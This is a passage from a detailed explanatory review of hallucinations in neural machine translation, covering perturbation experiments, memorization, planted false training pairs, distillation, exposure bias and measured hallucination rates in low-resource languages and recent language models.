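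A translation model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible output y given a source x, but the probability of an output need not be low when the source is nonsense. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one for any source, whether it is a real sentence or the word "dog" repeated many times. The formula doesn't require the model to spread this probability over many outputs when the source is meaningless, so the model could put most of it on one irrelevant sentence.

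A translation's total probability also falls as it gets longer. A faithful translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent, while a wrong translation of one token could have a probability of 30 per cent. Averaging over tokens removes much of this effect, but the average would also have to be calibrated to show how likely a translation is to be correct, so that about 70 per cent of translations scored 0.7 were correct. Standard training never marks an output as correct or incorrect, and it includes no examples that could calibrate the scores for input as strange as repeated "dog".

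Xu and colleagues found that their models sometimes gave low scores to faithful translations containing rare words and high scores to hallucinations made of common ones.

The commenter's underlying point was that the source was unlike anything in the training data. Measuring that would require an estimate of p(x), the probability of the input, which a model of p(y | x) does not provide. The front end that Liberman suggested would supply something close to that estimate, so the two agreed more on this than their exchange suggests.

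### What a good explanation would allow

A good explanation should let researchers predict which inputs will fail, produce the failure on purpose and remove it without damaging anything else. Recent papers on standards for explaining neural networks propose similar criteria. Lee and colleagues want explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Biderman and colleagues want them to predict when a model will fail and which interventions would change that, but they add that these abilities are necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding. For example, a curve fitted to past results can predict the next result without explaining why it occurs.

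An explanation has to predict more than the cases that suggested it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish an explanation's fit to existing data from its success on data nobody had when it was proposed. They also value explanations that exclude many possible results. "Nonsense in, nonsense out" excludes few, because it would have fit a prophecy, a hotel description or a loop of one word equally well. Rush's explanation excludes more, since it implies fluent, unrelated output for very unfamiliar input, but it does not account for the correct translation of spaced copies of "plume".

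In 2017, users found strings that triggered the failure by trial and error, without knowing the cause. Producing the failure deliberately could test a proposed cause. If Colbath was right about religious texts, a model trained with them should produce scripture-like output from nonsense, and an otherwise identical model trained without them should not. If the second model still hallucinated about something else, that would show that the religious content and the failure to follow the source have at least partly separate causes.

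Removal is a demanding test because a crude fix can stop one strange output while missing others and blocking valid text. A filter that blocks any word repeated more than 15 times would have stopped the prophecy, but it would also reject some song lyrics and do nothing about the German sentence in capitals. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Google Photos, which labelled Black users as apes. Google spent years on unsuccessful remedies and finally disabled the recognition of primates. Orgad and colleagues propose checking whether an intervention preserves unrelated abilities and comparing it with simpler remedies such as further training. A repaired translator should still handle ordinary sentences and repeat a word when the source does.

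Current methods often do not achieve this. Lee and colleagues report that changing features found inside language models tends to affect several behaviours at once and to work on some inputs but not on similar ones. In one case, a feature linked to refusing requests was identified from text in chat format but did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

A model that passes one of these tests may fail another. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One required equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also required proper nesting. The rules give different answers for strings such as ")(", and the team kept all such strings out of training. Every model classified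 ordinary strings almost perfectly, but the models differed in how they classified the excluded ones.

Researchers could usually predict which models would apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings by checking whether their attention patterns tracked nesting on ordinary ones. But the patterns did not reliably show how the models applied the rule. When the researchers switched off the parts that produced these patterns, they found that some had been interfering with the rule.

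Some of the simplest models classified unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone, a shortcut they did not use on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from an early stage of training. If translation networks contain similar leftovers, a row of repeated words might trigger them even though tests on ordinary sentences could miss them entirely. The effects of ablation (switching off parts of a model) on ordinary strings were also only weakly related to its effects on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who wants to know which part of a translator produces strange text from repeated words should therefore test ablation on both repeated words and normal sentences.

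## Experiments that change the input or the training data

Researchers who train their own translation models can change one thing at a time. Some have altered the source sentence while keeping the model fixed, and others have altered the training data or the training method. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used models that are small by current standards. They also started from real sentences instead of one word typed 19 times, so their results apply to the prophecy only by analogy.

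### Adding one token

Agarwal and colleagues devised the usual test for hallucinations under perturbation, which inserts a single token into a sentence that the model translated adequately. *Hallucination*, an online summary of their 2018 paper, describes the procedure. The main model translated German into English and was a small version of Google's 2016 system, with one LSTM layer in the encoder and two in the decoder. The inserted tokens were the 100 most common in the vocabulary, the 100 least common, 100 of intermediate frequency, and punctuation marks. The team placed them at the start of the sentence, at the end, just before the last token, or at a random point in the middle.

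The translation of an altered sentence counted as a hallucination only if it scored below 0.01 against the translation of the original sentence. The score is an adjusted form of BLEU that weights single words at 1.0 and two-word sequences at 0.8, and ignores the longer sequences that ordinary BLEU also counts. Because any shared word raises the adjusted score so much, two translations that score below 0.01 have almost no words in common.

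*Hallucination* reports that researchers could make 73 per cent of the sentences fail with greedy decoding and 48 per cent with beam search. A larger vocabulary of 32,000 tokens also lowered the failure rate. A tiny two-layer transformer failed on about 15 per cent, although its translations were slightly worse to begin with.

These figures are the shares of sentences that failed at least once, and each sentence had many chances to fail. If each insertion had only a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a collapse, the chance of at least one collapse in 1,000 independent attempts on the same sentence would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The 73 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how often a stray token ruins a translation. It is a better guide to how often someone would find a failure by looking for one, as Language Log readers did in 2017 when they tried string after string.

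Raunak and colleagues say that the start of the sentence was the most reliable place to add the extra token to cause hallucinations, and they used only that position in their own tests. *Hallucination* supports this in one passage but says in another that the start produced the fewest hallucinations.

A later experiment supports the first reading. Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, took 200 Romanian sentences that a transformer had translated well into English. At the same places in these sentences, they inserted either a special token that stands for any symbol missing from the model's vocabulary or "e", a frequent Romanian token. The unknown token damaged the translations far more, especially when it was near the start of the sentence. It had much less effect on an Estonian-English model, whose altered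 translations kept a BLEU score of at least 50 out of 100 against the unaltered ones, while the Romanian model's fell to about 30. The Romanian model had noisier training data, which may explain the difference, but the two models also translated from different languages.

Unknown tokens also caused problems in unaltered text, where human judges gave the lowest quality ratings to sentences that contained at least one. One such sentence was about a journalist who had founded a Romanian-language periodical in 1996. Its only unknown token seems to have been an opening quotation mark, but the model translated the sentence as a provision about a subparagraph of a European Union directive.

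### Edits that leave the sentence correct

An inserted token usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, so some translation errors are to be expected. Fadaee and Monz avoided this problem in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) by making only edits that kept the sentence correct. They deleted a common adverb, raised a number by up to five, swapped "he" and "she", or inserted a frequent word where it fitted the neighbouring words. This produced 10,000 variations on sentences from standard German-English test sets, which they translated with an LSTM model and a transformer.

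Ideally, such an edit changes one or two tokens of the translation. Fadaee and Monz called a change major if the two translations differed by more than 10 token edits and the differences spread over more than 10 positions. Major changes occurred in 18 per cent of the LSTM's translations and 13 per cent of the transformer's. Human annotators compared 400 pairs and found that translation quality changed in 26 per cent of cases for the LSTM and 19 per cent for the transformer.

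In one example, a German sentence reports that eight people were hurt when a coach carrying 43 senior citizens crashed. The English translation was clumsy but conveyed this meaning. When 43 was changed to 45, the translation described "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger". The number doesn't affect the sentence's grammar, but changing it led the model to attach the passengers' age group to the coach.

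The annotators mainly found paraphrases and dropped words rather than hallucinations, and even the bad translations kept much of the source. The experiment shows that trained models can rewrite large parts of an ordinary translation after a trivial edit to the input. Repetition therefore isn't needed to explain the abrupt jumps that Google Translate users reported, such as the switch from one sentence to another at the 25th copy of some Thai characters. The experiment doesn't explain why the output lost all connection with the source.

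### Attempts to remove the failure

If unstable dynamics in the network cause hallucinations, as Mark Liberman suspected, a more stable network should produce fewer. Agarwal and colleagues tested two changes meant to reduce this instability. One tied the decoder's initial state to the last step of the encoder. The other replaced the LSTM cells with a "chaos-free network", a recurrent design that cannot behave chaotically. According to *Hallucination*, the chaos-free network produced significantly more hallucinations than the original.

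This counts against the idea that chaos in the recurrent state is the main cause. It does not rule out every kind of instability, because a small change in two probabilities can still lead a chaos-free decoder to produce different output. Replacing the cells may also have made the network a worse translator in other ways. Raunak and colleagues describe attempts to base a remedy on decoder stability as inconclusive. Agarwal and colleagues found that measures of the decoder's stability differed when it hallucinated, but that difference could be a result of the hallucination rather than its cause.

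Data augmentation worked better. The team added a second copy of the whole training set in which every source sentence contained an extra token but kept its correct translation. The model could then learn to ignore the extra token, and Agarwal and colleagues report a significant fall in hallucinations. However, *Hallucination* reports that the method worked best against the kinds of token, and the positions, that the augmented data had included.

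Developers could presumably teach a translator to copy or condense repeated words by adding examples to its training data. That might have prevented the prophecy without improving the output for random syllables. Training on artificial typing errors may be similarly limited. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) review earlier work and report contradictory findings on whether it helps with real errors. They also warn that too much noise in the training data can reduce quality on clean text.

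Tang and colleagues changed the training objective instead. They continued training their Romanian model with an added penalty for spreading its reliance thinly across the source. Translation quality, measured by translating the output back into Romanian, improved much more than with further training alone. The model recovered the main meaning of the sentence about the journalist, though it left out the periodical's name.

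### Sentences the model has memorized

The insertion test easily disrupts the translation of some sentences but not others. Raunak and colleagues proposed that the vulnerable sentences are those the model has memorized. A model can translate "they have the same brain" by combining patterns from thousands of other sentences. But if a sentence is unlike the rest of the training data, the model may translate it correctly only because it was trained on that exact sentence and its translation.

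They measured this with a memorization value, adapting an estimator that Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang had developed for classification:

mem(i) = average score on pair i of models trained with it − average score on pair i of models trained without it.

If, hypothetically, models trained with a sentence pair scored 0.95 on it and models trained without it scored 0.30, the pair's memorization value would be 0.65. Retraining a model once for each of 160,000 pairs would take far too much computation, so the team trained ten transformers on random subsets of about 101,000 pairs each. On average, each pair was missing from the training data of three or four models. The team discarded any pair missing from fewer than two.

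They then compared the 100 most memorized sentences with 100 drawn at random from the rest. They added each of 30 common tokens, one at a time, to the start of every sentence. The results depended on how they scored the translations when computing the memorization values. The finest-grained measure, chrF, counts sequences of characters shared with the human translation. BLEU counts shared words and phrases, and the coarsest measure counts only exact matches.

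| Score behind the memorization value | Random sentences that hallucinated | Memorized sentences that hallucinated | Successful insertions, random | Successful insertions, memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 1 of 100 | 51 of 100 | 1 | 431 |
| BLEU | 2 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 2 | 180 |
| Exact match | 4 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 5 | 30 |

With chrF, the contrast is very large. But the 431 hallucinations came from up to 3,000 insertions, so most insertions did not cause hallucinations, even in memorized sentences. With exact matching, the difference between 8 and 4 sentences could easily be chance. This does not contradict the other rows, because each pair either matches exactly or does not, and with only ten models that measure can hardly rank the sentences. But the result does depend on using a fine-grained score.

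The comparison is also correlational, because the researchers did not choose at random which sentences the models would memorize, and memorized sentences differ from others in several ways. In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) measured memorization for five million sentence pairs by training 40 transformers for each of five language pairs. Sentence pairs with rare words, longer sentences and words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces had higher memorization values. Each of these features might make a sentence fragile even if the model had not memorized it.

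Another difficulty is that a high memorization value, by definition, means that models translate the sentence badly when it is missing from their training data. If an extra token at the front stops the model from matching the memorized sentence, the model has to translate it by general rules, which the high value already implies it does poorly. On this reading, memorization explains which correct translations are easily disrupted, while the hallucination comes from a lack of similar training examples. That lack is also a natural explanation for the strange output from repeated "dog".

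Several of the most memorized sentences are themselves repetitive. One German source reads "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", with the translation "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", and has a memorization value of 0.94. Another explains that even plus even gives even, and odd plus odd gives even. A third repeats "beweg dich! nein!" ("move! no!") three times in German, but its English translation repeats it only twice. These are selected examples, and Raunak and colleagues do not report whether any of them were among the 51 that produced hallucinations. The examples suggest that models of this size had not learned a general rule for translating repeated words, so a model that translates four repetitions of "mjam" correctly only because it has memorized that pair has no rule to apply to 19 repetitions.

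### Planting false translations

The memorization tests explain some failures on altered sentences. Natural hallucinations occur on unaltered sentences, and Raunak and colleagues suspected that mismatched sentence pairs in the training data caused them. Developers collect much of their training text from the web with programs that match sentences automatically, and these programs sometimes pair a sentence with text that isn't its translation.

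To test this, the team added 21,000 false pairs to about 160,000 genuine ones, mostly from transcribed talks. They did this in four ways, trained a separate model each time, and had each model translate the same 21 German sentences. One of these sentences says that something is an unpleasant situation to avoid in future. The model trained without false pairs translated it correctly and hallucinated on none of the 21.

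| False pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences | Output for the "unpleasant situation" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different unrelated translation | 7 hallucinations | "the us, in particular, is not alone" |
| 21 sources, each repeated 1,000 times with a different unrelated translation every time | 16 oscillatory hallucinations | A repetitive sentence about the US and "the past two decades" |
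| 21 translations, each repeated 1,000 times with a different unrelated source every time | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copies of training sentences | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this" |
| 21 unrelated pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | All 21 false translations reproduced | "that is what she said" |

A plausible explanation for the second row is that a model trained on 1,000 incompatible translations of the same source learns to spread its predictions over many continuations, because no single one is right. Common phrases would then be the most likely choice at each step, and the output would keep repeating them. The researchers suggest that such data makes the decoder unstable, but they did not study how training produced the effect.

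In the third row, the 21 test sentences were absent from the training data, so the model had never learned to connect them with the football player. It had learned to produce one of a few English outputs for many unrelated sentences of the same general kind, and it did the same for new sentences of that kind.

This experiment gives much stronger evidence of cause than the memorization study, because the team planted the false pairs itself and trained a comparison model without them. Eight copies in 21 sentences is 38 per cent, but with so few sentences the true rate could be anywhere between about 20 and 60 per cent. The effects were also weaker when the models translated from English into German, with 10 oscillatory hallucinations instead of 16 and 2 copies instead of 8.

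Ordinary testing would have missed most of this damage. The clean German-English model scored 33.65 BLEU on the standard test set, and the four models trained with false pairs scored between 33.26 and 34.03. A developer using only this score might have chosen the model that produced 16 oscillatory hallucinations.

False pairs may not do as much harm at the rates found in real data. The planted pairs made up about 12 per cent of the training set, and in three of the four designs each false source or translation occurred 1,000 times. Dankers and colleagues found that models mostly fail to memorize isolated false pairs. One of their examples matches "She's not a child anymore" with a German sentence telling someone called Matthew that he spoiled the child. Models still had difficulty reproducing pairs with so little in common after 100 passes through the training data. But false pairs need not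 be memorized to do harm, since 21,000 unrepeated ones still led to seven hallucinations (first row of the table).

Raunak and colleagues therefore recommend filtering the training data. Repeated patterns are easy to catch, because a program can count how often the same source occurs with different translations, or the same translation with different sources. Unrepeated false pairs are harder to catch because finding them requires a judgement about meaning. Their clean model shows roughly the best that a perfect filter could do on these 21 sentences. It doesn't show whether filtering would help with repeated "dog", which would still be unfamiliar to a model trained only on correct translations.

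### How false translations spread

Developers often train one translation model on the output of another. In back-translation, they have a model translate target-language text into the source language, then add the resulting sentence pairs to the human translations. If that model hallucinates, the next one trains on pairs whose meanings don't match.

Raunak and colleagues used their English-German models to back-translate a million English sentences. An automatic check took the 1 per cent of outputs least similar in meaning to their source, at most 10,000, and flagged those that also either repeated phrases or appeared as the translation of several different sources. The model that had learned 21 overused translations produced 7,280 flagged outputs, and the one trained on 21,000 unrepeated false pairs produced 5,009. The models with the other two patterns produced 3 and 12. The researchers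 acknowledge that their check missed most oscillatory outputs, so the low figure for the oscillating model is probably an underestimate.

Sequence-level knowledge distillation works in a similar way. A large "teacher" model translates the training sources, and a smaller, faster "student" learns from those translations instead of the human ones. The same check flagged 41 of the original human translations, 120 translations by a teacher trained without planted noise, and 688 by the teacher with overused translations. Raunak and colleagues predicted that student models would perform worse as a result, but left the test to later work.

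In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained student models on teacher models' translations, using 12 to 48 million sentence pairs and five translation directions. They compared each student with a model of the same size trained on the human translations. On average the students produced 31 per cent more oscillatory hallucinations, though the increase varied widely and was absent for Polish to English. One student's German translation of a sentence about stewards who publish revelations repeated "in der Regel" ("as a rule") over and over. The students also gave the same translation for many different source sentences about 14 per cent more often than the comparison models, although less often than their teachers.

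The students nevertheless translated better overall, which helps explain why developers keep using the method. They also memorized more of the original data, although they never trained on it directly. Dankers and Raunak counted cases in which a model produced the complete human translation after receiving no more than three quarters of the source. In one case, a student wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" when the Polish text it received had not yet mentioned football. Among exact matches, the share of such cases was 57 per cent larger for the students than for the comparison models.

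Before the teacher produced its translations, the researchers tuned it for 200 steps on 500,000 pairs that it already reproduced closely and confidently. Its students then had 59 per cent fewer oscillatory hallucinations, with little change in overall quality. Tuning on random pairs did not help. The results confirm on a much larger scale that hallucinations can pass from one model to the next and that cleaner data can reduce them. The researchers did not test the link between memorized sentences and inserted tokens at that scale.

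### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

Wang and Sennrich tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucinations on unfamiliar text. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, when a model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, and translation, when it continues from its own output. They trained German-English transformers on medical documents and tested them on medical text, laws, computer manuals, film subtitles and the Koran.

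Human annotators classed 1 to 2 per cent of the medical translations as hallucinations, compared with 33 to 35 per cent of the non-medical ones. The German for "We found him" became "Do not pass it". A line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", a typical warning in medicine leaflets.

The team then continued training with a method called minimum risk training. The model writes several candidate translations of each source, and training lowers the probability of those that overlap little with the human translation. In symbols, it minimises the expected error

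R = Σ p(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y),

where ỹ is a candidate, y is the human translation and Δ is one minus a BLEU score. Because the model learns from its own outputs, the mismatch disappears. Hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 35 to 29 per cent in one pair of models and from 33 to 26 per cent in another.

Minimum risk training also rewards word overlap directly, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing exposure bias. A general gain in quality is unlikely to explain it, because label smoothing raised BLEU on unfamiliar text by more than minimum risk training did but barely changed the hallucination rate. More importantly, roughly four fifths of the hallucinations remained after minimum risk training, so exposure bias can be only part of the cause, as Wang and Sennrich conclude.

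Their most useful result for explaining the prophecy concerns the probabilities of individual words. They gave the medical model sources from the other fields and compared, word by word, the probabilities it assigned to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable for the first few words, but after that the two were about equally probable. A hallucination is therefore at a clear disadvantage only in its first few words. If Google Translate behaved the same way, too little influence from the repeated "dog" on those first words would have been enough to allow the prophecy.

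An error at the beginning of a translation can cause a hallucination even when the source is unchanged. For *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), researchers inserted an unknown token at the start of the translation and let the model continue. Some translations that had scored at least 20 BLEU fell to 3 or less, a threshold looser than the one in the 2018 test. However, an unknown token is a stranger error than most that a decoder makes by itself.

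The same reasoning may explain why experiments disagree about beam search. Practitioners had long reported that wide beams can make translations worse, a problem that Ott, Auli and colleagues studied in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). In the medical experiment, hallucinations rose from 27 per cent with greedy decoding to 39 per cent with a beam of 50, but in the insertion test of 2018, beam search reduced them. Wang and Sennrich note that the first words of a correct translation have a much larger lead on familiar text, so an unrelated candidate rarely survives. On such text, beam search can recover from one bad choice. On unfamiliar text, a wider beam keeps more unrelated openings alive, and some of them later overtake the correct translation. The 2018 test fits this account because it used sentences that the model could already translate, but it also used a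 different kind of network.

### How far this supports the Bible explanation

Three of these experiments show that the subject of a hallucination can come from the training data. The medical model translated a line of scripture as a warning about machinery. The model with overused translations copied whole training sentences. Many of the Romanian model's hallucinations read like European Union legislation, although Tang and colleagues do not trace them to particular documents. None of the experiments tested Sean Colbath's suggestion directly by training a model on the Bible and then giving it repeated words.

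The planted-noise experiment may also help explain why systems produce biblical text. If a multilingual system learned to translate into English from Bibles in hundreds of languages, each English verse would be the correct output for hundreds of different sources. This resembles the experiment, where pairing one translation with many sources produced verbatim copies. But Raunak and colleagues planted false translations, and their experiment does not show whether correct ones would have the same effect.

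That mechanism might be expected to produce a recognisable verse, and the prophecy is not one. But a model can also imitate the style of its training data without copying it, as the medical model did, so this does not rule out religious training data.

The source text can also influence what the output is about. The line from the Koran was a command not to do something, and so was the medical warning that replaced it. The model may have kept the form of the sentence and filled it with content common in its training data. Repeated "dog" has no sentence form to keep, so the training data and chance would determine more of the output.

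These results support Colbath's idea about why the output was religious, though it remains untested on Google's system. In the medical experiment, the training data explains the leaflet language, while the unfamiliar input and exposure bias help explain why the model produced that language instead of a translation.

### Larger and newer models

Newer systems handle at least one kind of altered input, typing errors, much better than older ones. Peters and Martins added typing errors to a growing share of the words in a test set and measured how fast quality fell. They compared OPUS-MT, a family of small transformers that each translate one language pair, with three larger systems: NLLB, an encoder-decoder model for 202 languages; TowerInstruct, a language model adapted for translation; and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model. They scored quality with COMET, which uses a neural network to compare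 a translation with the source and a human reference.

| English to French | COMET on clean text | Estimated points lost with two letters swapped in every word | Estimated points lost with one letter doubled in every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 87.7 | 71.0 | 47.4 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion parameters) | 88.1 | 21.8 | 3.6 |
| TowerInstruct (7 billion) | 88.8 | 18.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

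The systems perform almost equally well on clean text but very differently on noisy text. Differences in size or multilingual training do not seem to explain this. Swapped letters degraded the translations of M2M-100, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly as much as those of OPUS-MT, while an NLLB model of almost the same size, also multilingual, did about as well as the larger NLLB. Peters and Martins do not settle on a cause. GPT-3.5's result cannot establish one, because OpenAI has not published the model's design or training data.

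The percentages from 2018 should therefore not be applied to current translators. These results also don't show that the newer systems would handle repeated words well. A misspelled sentence still has a meaning, and web text used for training contains many misspellings, whereas "dog" typed 19 times has almost no meaning. Doubling one letter in each word is also a much milder form of repetition than repeating a whole word. COMET measures average quality, so it does not separate a hallucination from an ordinary bad translation. When Peters and Martins swapped letters in French sentences, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English as the noise increased. NLLB's accuracy fell considerably, so readers would have had less and less warning that its translations were wrong.

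## How often translators hallucinate on real text

Researchers can produce many hallucinations by altering sentences or planting false translations, but their figures are a poor guide to how often hallucinations occur in everyday use. Measuring that rate requires someone to read translations of unaltered text, and a good system hallucinates so rarely that most of those translations will contain no hallucinations.

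In 2022, Guerreiro and colleagues used automatic detectors to reduce the number of translations people had to check. They trained a transformer on two thirds of a German-English collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs, removed badly matched pairs from the rest, and had the model translate the 1.3 million sentences that remained. For each detector, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and 250 more from roughly the worst 0.4 per cent. Professional translators then labelled the 3,415 selected translations.

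The annotators judged 60 per cent of the flagged translations correct and found ordinary errors in another 1,073. The remaining 294 were hallucinations, of which 118 were fully detached from the source, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory. That is 9 per cent of the translations they read, but the detectors had chosen those translations because they looked bad. Across all 1.3 million sentences, the rate is a little over 2 in 10,000. At that rate, a service handling 18 million translations a day, the volume Google reported for Chinese to English in 2016, would produce about 4,000 hallucinations a day. The true rate may be higher, since nobody read the translations that no detector had flagged.

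Many of the 294 were nearly identical. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, reused this dataset at the translation company Language Weaver and counted "The staff were very friendly and helpful" 104 times among its hallucinations. They suspected the data was synthetic, but a real model had produced the sentences. Raunak and colleagues also got one stock output for many sources when they planted overused translations in the training data. Only four of the 44 distinct fully detached translations matched a training translation word for word, fewer than that experiment might suggest, though the others contained long stretches of text that was frequent in the training data.

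### The model's own probability as a warning

The labels also made it possible to compare hallucination detectors. The best detector that needs no human reference translation was the average log-probability per token, which the model already computes as it translates. It did about as well as COMET, which needs a reference. A version of COMET that works without a reference found fewer than half as many hallucinations.

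Checks for particular symptoms did worse. The search for repeated four-word sequences raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. A search for translations that recur across different source sentences flagged 47 outputs, of which 10 were hallucinations.

This partly supports the Language Log reader who expected Google Translate to give its strange sentences a low probability. A very low score is a useful warning, but it also flags correct translations, which made up a third of a random sample of 200 flagged ones. The test used clean German of the kind the model had trained on, so it doesn't show whether the score would be low for repeated "dog".

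### Languages with little translated text

In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues extended the count beyond German and English, which have abundant translated text, to more than 100 translation directions. They tested the M2M-100 family of encoder-decoder models and SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate the largest of them. They used two automatic checks. One flagged outputs with a very low source contribution, the estimated share of a prediction that comes from the source text, and the other flagged loops. The team set strict thresholds to avoid false alarms, so the counts probably miss some hallucinations.

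The table gives the average rate for 64 directions between English and 32 other languages, on sentences from Wikipedia.

| Model (parameters) | Low-resource directions, average | Low-resource directions, median | Medium-resource, average | High-resource, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100 (418 million) | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100 (1.2 billion) | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
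| M2M-100 (12 billion) | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 (330 million) | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The amount of training text matters far more than the size of the model. Making M2M-100 nearly thirty times larger almost eliminated hallucinations in medium- and high-resource languages, but reduced the average rate in low-resource languages only from 15 to 11 per cent. The medians are much lower than the averages, so a few translation directions with very high rates account for most of the low-resource total. Outside this set, the middle-sized model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu, pairs for which it had seen little or no translated text.

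SMaLL100 is the smallest model and hallucinated least in low-resource languages. Its developers gave every language pair an equal share of the training examples and used three decoder layers instead of M2M-100's twelve. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that a weaker decoder has to rely more on the encoder's representation of the source, and SMaLL100 showed higher source contributions. But the comparison cannot separate the effects of the decoder and the training data, because both changed. A lower hallucination rate also did not mean better translations, because output can follow the source closely and still be wrong.

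Hallucinations were more frequent when translating out of English. The middle-sized model's hallucination rate averaged 4.1 per cent out of English and 2.3 per cent into English. Language Log's collectors chose strings for their effect, and most of their striking examples were in English, which gave them the opposite impression. In medium- and high-resource languages, nearly all hallucinations into English were loops, while fluent text detached from the source was more common in low-resource languages. The prophecy, a fluent English passage produced from text labelled as Maori, fits the low-resource pattern.

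Unfamiliar subject matter had less effect than earlier work implied. Wang and Sennrich's medical model had hallucinated on about a third of non-medical sentences, but the M2M-100 models did no worse overall on COVID-19 material than on Wikipedia. The M2M-100 models were trained on text from across the web, so their training data probably included medical text.

More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language. The same toxic sentences appeared for different source texts and from different models, and SMaLL100 reproduced those of the model it was trained to imitate. The team found translations that exactly matched the toxic outputs in the web data behind the training set, which suggests that the models learned them there.

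### Language models on Dinka and Kanuri

The 2023 count left out ChatGPT because measuring source contribution requires access to a model's internals. The team also tested ChatGPT on slightly altered sentences, and it often used the wrong language, added text or failed to translate. In one case, it replied that a sentence was English and "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese". ChatGPT produced no loops, and asking again usually fixed the problem.

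Newer language models still invent whole sentences when they have little ability in the source language. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five language models on 2,100 sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. They read a selection of the language models' English output and found that hallucinations were common in translations from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. For the test's conversations between doctors and patients, the entire output was often invented.

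GPT-5.4 turned a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance powers into "The people have ten fingers and ten toes", followed by a remark about counting them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite turned a Dinka sentence about antiseptic soap into an instruction that people "should be killed immediately". Sometimes one recognised word determined the subject of the translation, as when a Kanuri sentence about face masks in Panama became a passage about the Panama Papers and tax evasion.

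Bansal and colleagues had four evaluators compare Gemini's English translations of 42 Dinka sentences with the reference text. The evaluators gave the lowest score to between 38 and 60 per cent of the sentences. That score covers any critical error, including misleading mistranslations, so the share of hallucinations, which the study did not count, may be smaller. For Hindi, the same evaluators gave the lowest score to at most one sentence in 42.

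### Religious themes

Many of the invented sentences had religious themes. GPT-4o translated the Nigerian Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray". Gemini, translating a Dinka sentence about drive-in testing, added that the people tested "were all remembered in prayer". Some translations from better-supported languages had an archaic tone. GPT-5.4-mini translated the Lingala for "March 19" as "the 19th day of the third month" and the Lingala for "doctors" as "healers".

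The source texts were about a pandemic, so the prayers must have come from what the models had learned. This fits Sean Colbath's suggestion that the 2018 prophecies appeared because systems fall back on religious text in languages where they have little other training text. It also shows that religious hallucinations can occur without nonsense input or an older type of network.

The evidence for Colbath's idea is still weaker than for the toxic Tamil sentences, where researchers found the text in the training data. Nobody outside the companies can search these models' training data, and without a count, nobody can tell whether religion is more common in these hallucinations than in those from Hindi, for example. The prayer mat suggests Muslim practice, so the Bible is probably not the only source. A model could have picked up that association from any text about the region. Researchers could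 test Colbath's idea on current models by taking several languages that a model translates equally badly and checking whether its hallucinations are more religious where scripture makes up more of the available text.

### Counting what language models add

Hallucination rates for language models depend heavily on what researchers count as a hallucination. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) had people label translations between Bangla and Sylheti, a related variety. Five language models, including GPT-4.1, LLaMA 4 and Grok 3, translated 200 sentences in each direction. With ordinary prompts, typically 15 to 17 per cent of the translations contained a hallucination. The rates were 12.6 to 13.8 per cent when the prompt supplied Sylheti grammar rules and a dictionary.

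These figures measure something milder than the M2M-100 averages for low-resource languages, though they look similar. The annotators marked any "semantically inconsistent" content, and the words highlighted as errors or hallucinations in the paper's examples include standard Bangla words used where Sylheti has its own. The improvement is also small. Even with both directions pooled, a rate of 15 per cent on 400 translations has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The improvement appeared in all five models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the researchers built part of the dictionary from the same corpus that supplied the test sentences, so the prompt might help less on other text.

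Vasileva and Sim use a broader term, overgeneration, for anything in a translation that the source does not support. Besides loops and detached text, they include partly detached output, such as "Certainly!" before a good translation, and minimally detached output, where a model adds a word or two. In one Dutch translation, a model added "van Noord-Korea" ("of North Korea") to a sentence about a nuclear and missile programme, though the English did not name the country. They also class a refusal to translate as detached, so a model that often refuses can have a higher overgeneration rate than one that often invents content.

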